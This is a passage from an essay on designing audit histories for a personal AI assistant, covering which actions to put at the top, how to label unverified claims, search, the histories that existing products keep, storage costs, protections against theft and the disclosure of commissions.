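The software needs a fixed rule for what goes at the top. Irreversibility alone won't work, because sending an email is irreversible too, and Anna would soon learn to skip a first section that listed thirty emails. A sensible rule might put contracts, payments above an amount she chooses, anything sensitive sent to a new recipient, and every action the software refused in that section. Any rule will sometimes leave an important action in the bottom section, so that section still gives the number of entries and a link to them.

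A claim about an outcome, such as "You are covered from 1 October", should link to the entry that supports it, in this case the insurer's confirmation. A claim with no confirmation in the history should be labelled "not verified". The display should also avoid green ticks, which may make a wrong claim more convincing.

In December, Anna will have a specific question, such as "Who received my claims history?" or "What did the assistant do because of the note on cheaper premiums?", and won't scroll through months of summaries to answer it. With the fields above, she can answer the first with a simple search by the data sent and the second by the memory entry used. A language model could turn her question into a search, but it should return the entries themselves and the search terms it used, so that she doesn't have to rely on a model's account. The search terms also help her interpret an empty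 result, since a search for only the word "claims" could miss an attachment named "damage_2024.pdf".

### What assistants show today

Current products have parts of this. Dots has the Activity view, and *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a "Recent Activity" list in the version from early October. Search didn't work in the conversation with the dot, so Voorhees expected users to scroll back through a long thread to find something from earlier in the day. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since redesigned the app, which may have fixed this. For purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, the permission field would be easy to fill in, because the software must already have the time of the user's approval and what was on the screen.

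Other features of ChatGPT show that OpenAI can build such histories. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users of GPT-6 Pro can have several agents work on parts of a task and open each completed part to see what that agent did. Since September, a security history has listed sign-ins and changes to security settings, with the time, place and device. A similar list of purchases, cancellations and outgoing data would give Anna much of what she needs.

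A page called Scheduled lets users review and pause planned tasks, but it doesn't show what the agent has already done. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now keep tabs on what you're up to* (2026) describes Computer History, a detailed timeline that OpenAI introduced in August. The feature records what the user does across websites and apps, rather than what the agent does, and turns it into memories.

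The session logs in Meta's Muse give users more raw material than a task list does, but a folder of logs has no layers. Users have to know that the folder exists, know which file to open, and recognise the important line in it.

Smaller companies that sell agents to businesses sometimes keep better records of what users permitted. Expertise AI's *Approvals* (2026) describes an assistant that pauses for approval before it sends an email or updates a record. Users can look up everything they approved or rejected, so refused actions stay visible. This works because the assistant asks every time. Anna had switched off approval requests, and most people who want an assistant to save them time will do the same.

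None of these descriptions mentions a deadline for undoing an action, a mark for unverified outcomes or a code that would reveal later changes to the record. The first two are mostly a matter of design. The third also requires a provider to give up some control over its own records, which is harder to win support for inside a company.

### Cost, theft and trade secrets

Storage and processing time are unlikely to make such a history too expensive for providers. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. At the same rate, a personal assistant producing 200 records a day would need about 70 to 145 megabytes a year. Signing a record takes about two milliseconds. An outside time stamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, but one per session is enough.

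The documents the assistant reads take up much more space. If each of the 200 records came with 100 kilobytes of text, a year's worth would be 7.3 gigabytes. At two US cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, that comes to less than two dollars a year per user, or about $18 million for ten million users. This is a real expense, but small next to the cost of running the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that the company first limited Dots to its Pro plan partly because they need so much computing power. A provider can also cut storage costs by keeping full text only for contracts, payments and sensitive mailings. Storing this much text is less of a problem than reading it, which the layered display is meant to make easier.

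The risk of theft is a more serious objection, because a complete history would give a thief much of what is in Anna's mailbox, already sorted by date and indexed.

The provider can avoid some of the danger by storing the text of messages separately from the entries, encrypting it and deleting it sooner, so that a stolen log contains mostly times, names and hashes. A thief can still test guesses against the hashes. For example, a thief who suspects that an entry contains the email address of one of fifty insurers can hash all fifty addresses and compare. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and storing that value with the text instead of in the log.

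Times and names can still be revealing. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared identifier lets companies link a user's activities across services, and that even a receipt for a hash reveals that something happened at a certain time. They suggest giving each company a different identifier for the same user and replacing the chain of earlier participants with a code that only the originating side can resolve. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. A user who fears a leak more than a bad purchase might reasonably want a shorter log, and should be able to choose one, provided the software explains what she'd lose in a dispute.

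Most of the fields don't reveal trade secrets, such as the assistant's instructions for comparing offers, though companies might also object to a detailed history on those grounds. The time of a payment, the recipient of an email and the pages the assistant opened are facts about Anna's affairs, and a competitor would learn little from them.

The provider can record a version number and a hash of the instructions. Sharif's draft already recommends including a hash of the agent's configuration in the first record of each session. Anna couldn't read the instructions, but if the case reached an authority or a court, the provider would have to produce a text that matches the September hash, so it couldn't substitute a more flattering version written in December.

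Commissions, however, should be disclosed. Suppose the assistant preferred Insurer A because Insurer A pays the provider for each new customer. Anna would want to know this more than anything else, though the provider might well call it confidential. The history doesn't need to include the ranking formula or the companies' contract, but its cost field should show that the provider earned €15 from her purchase.
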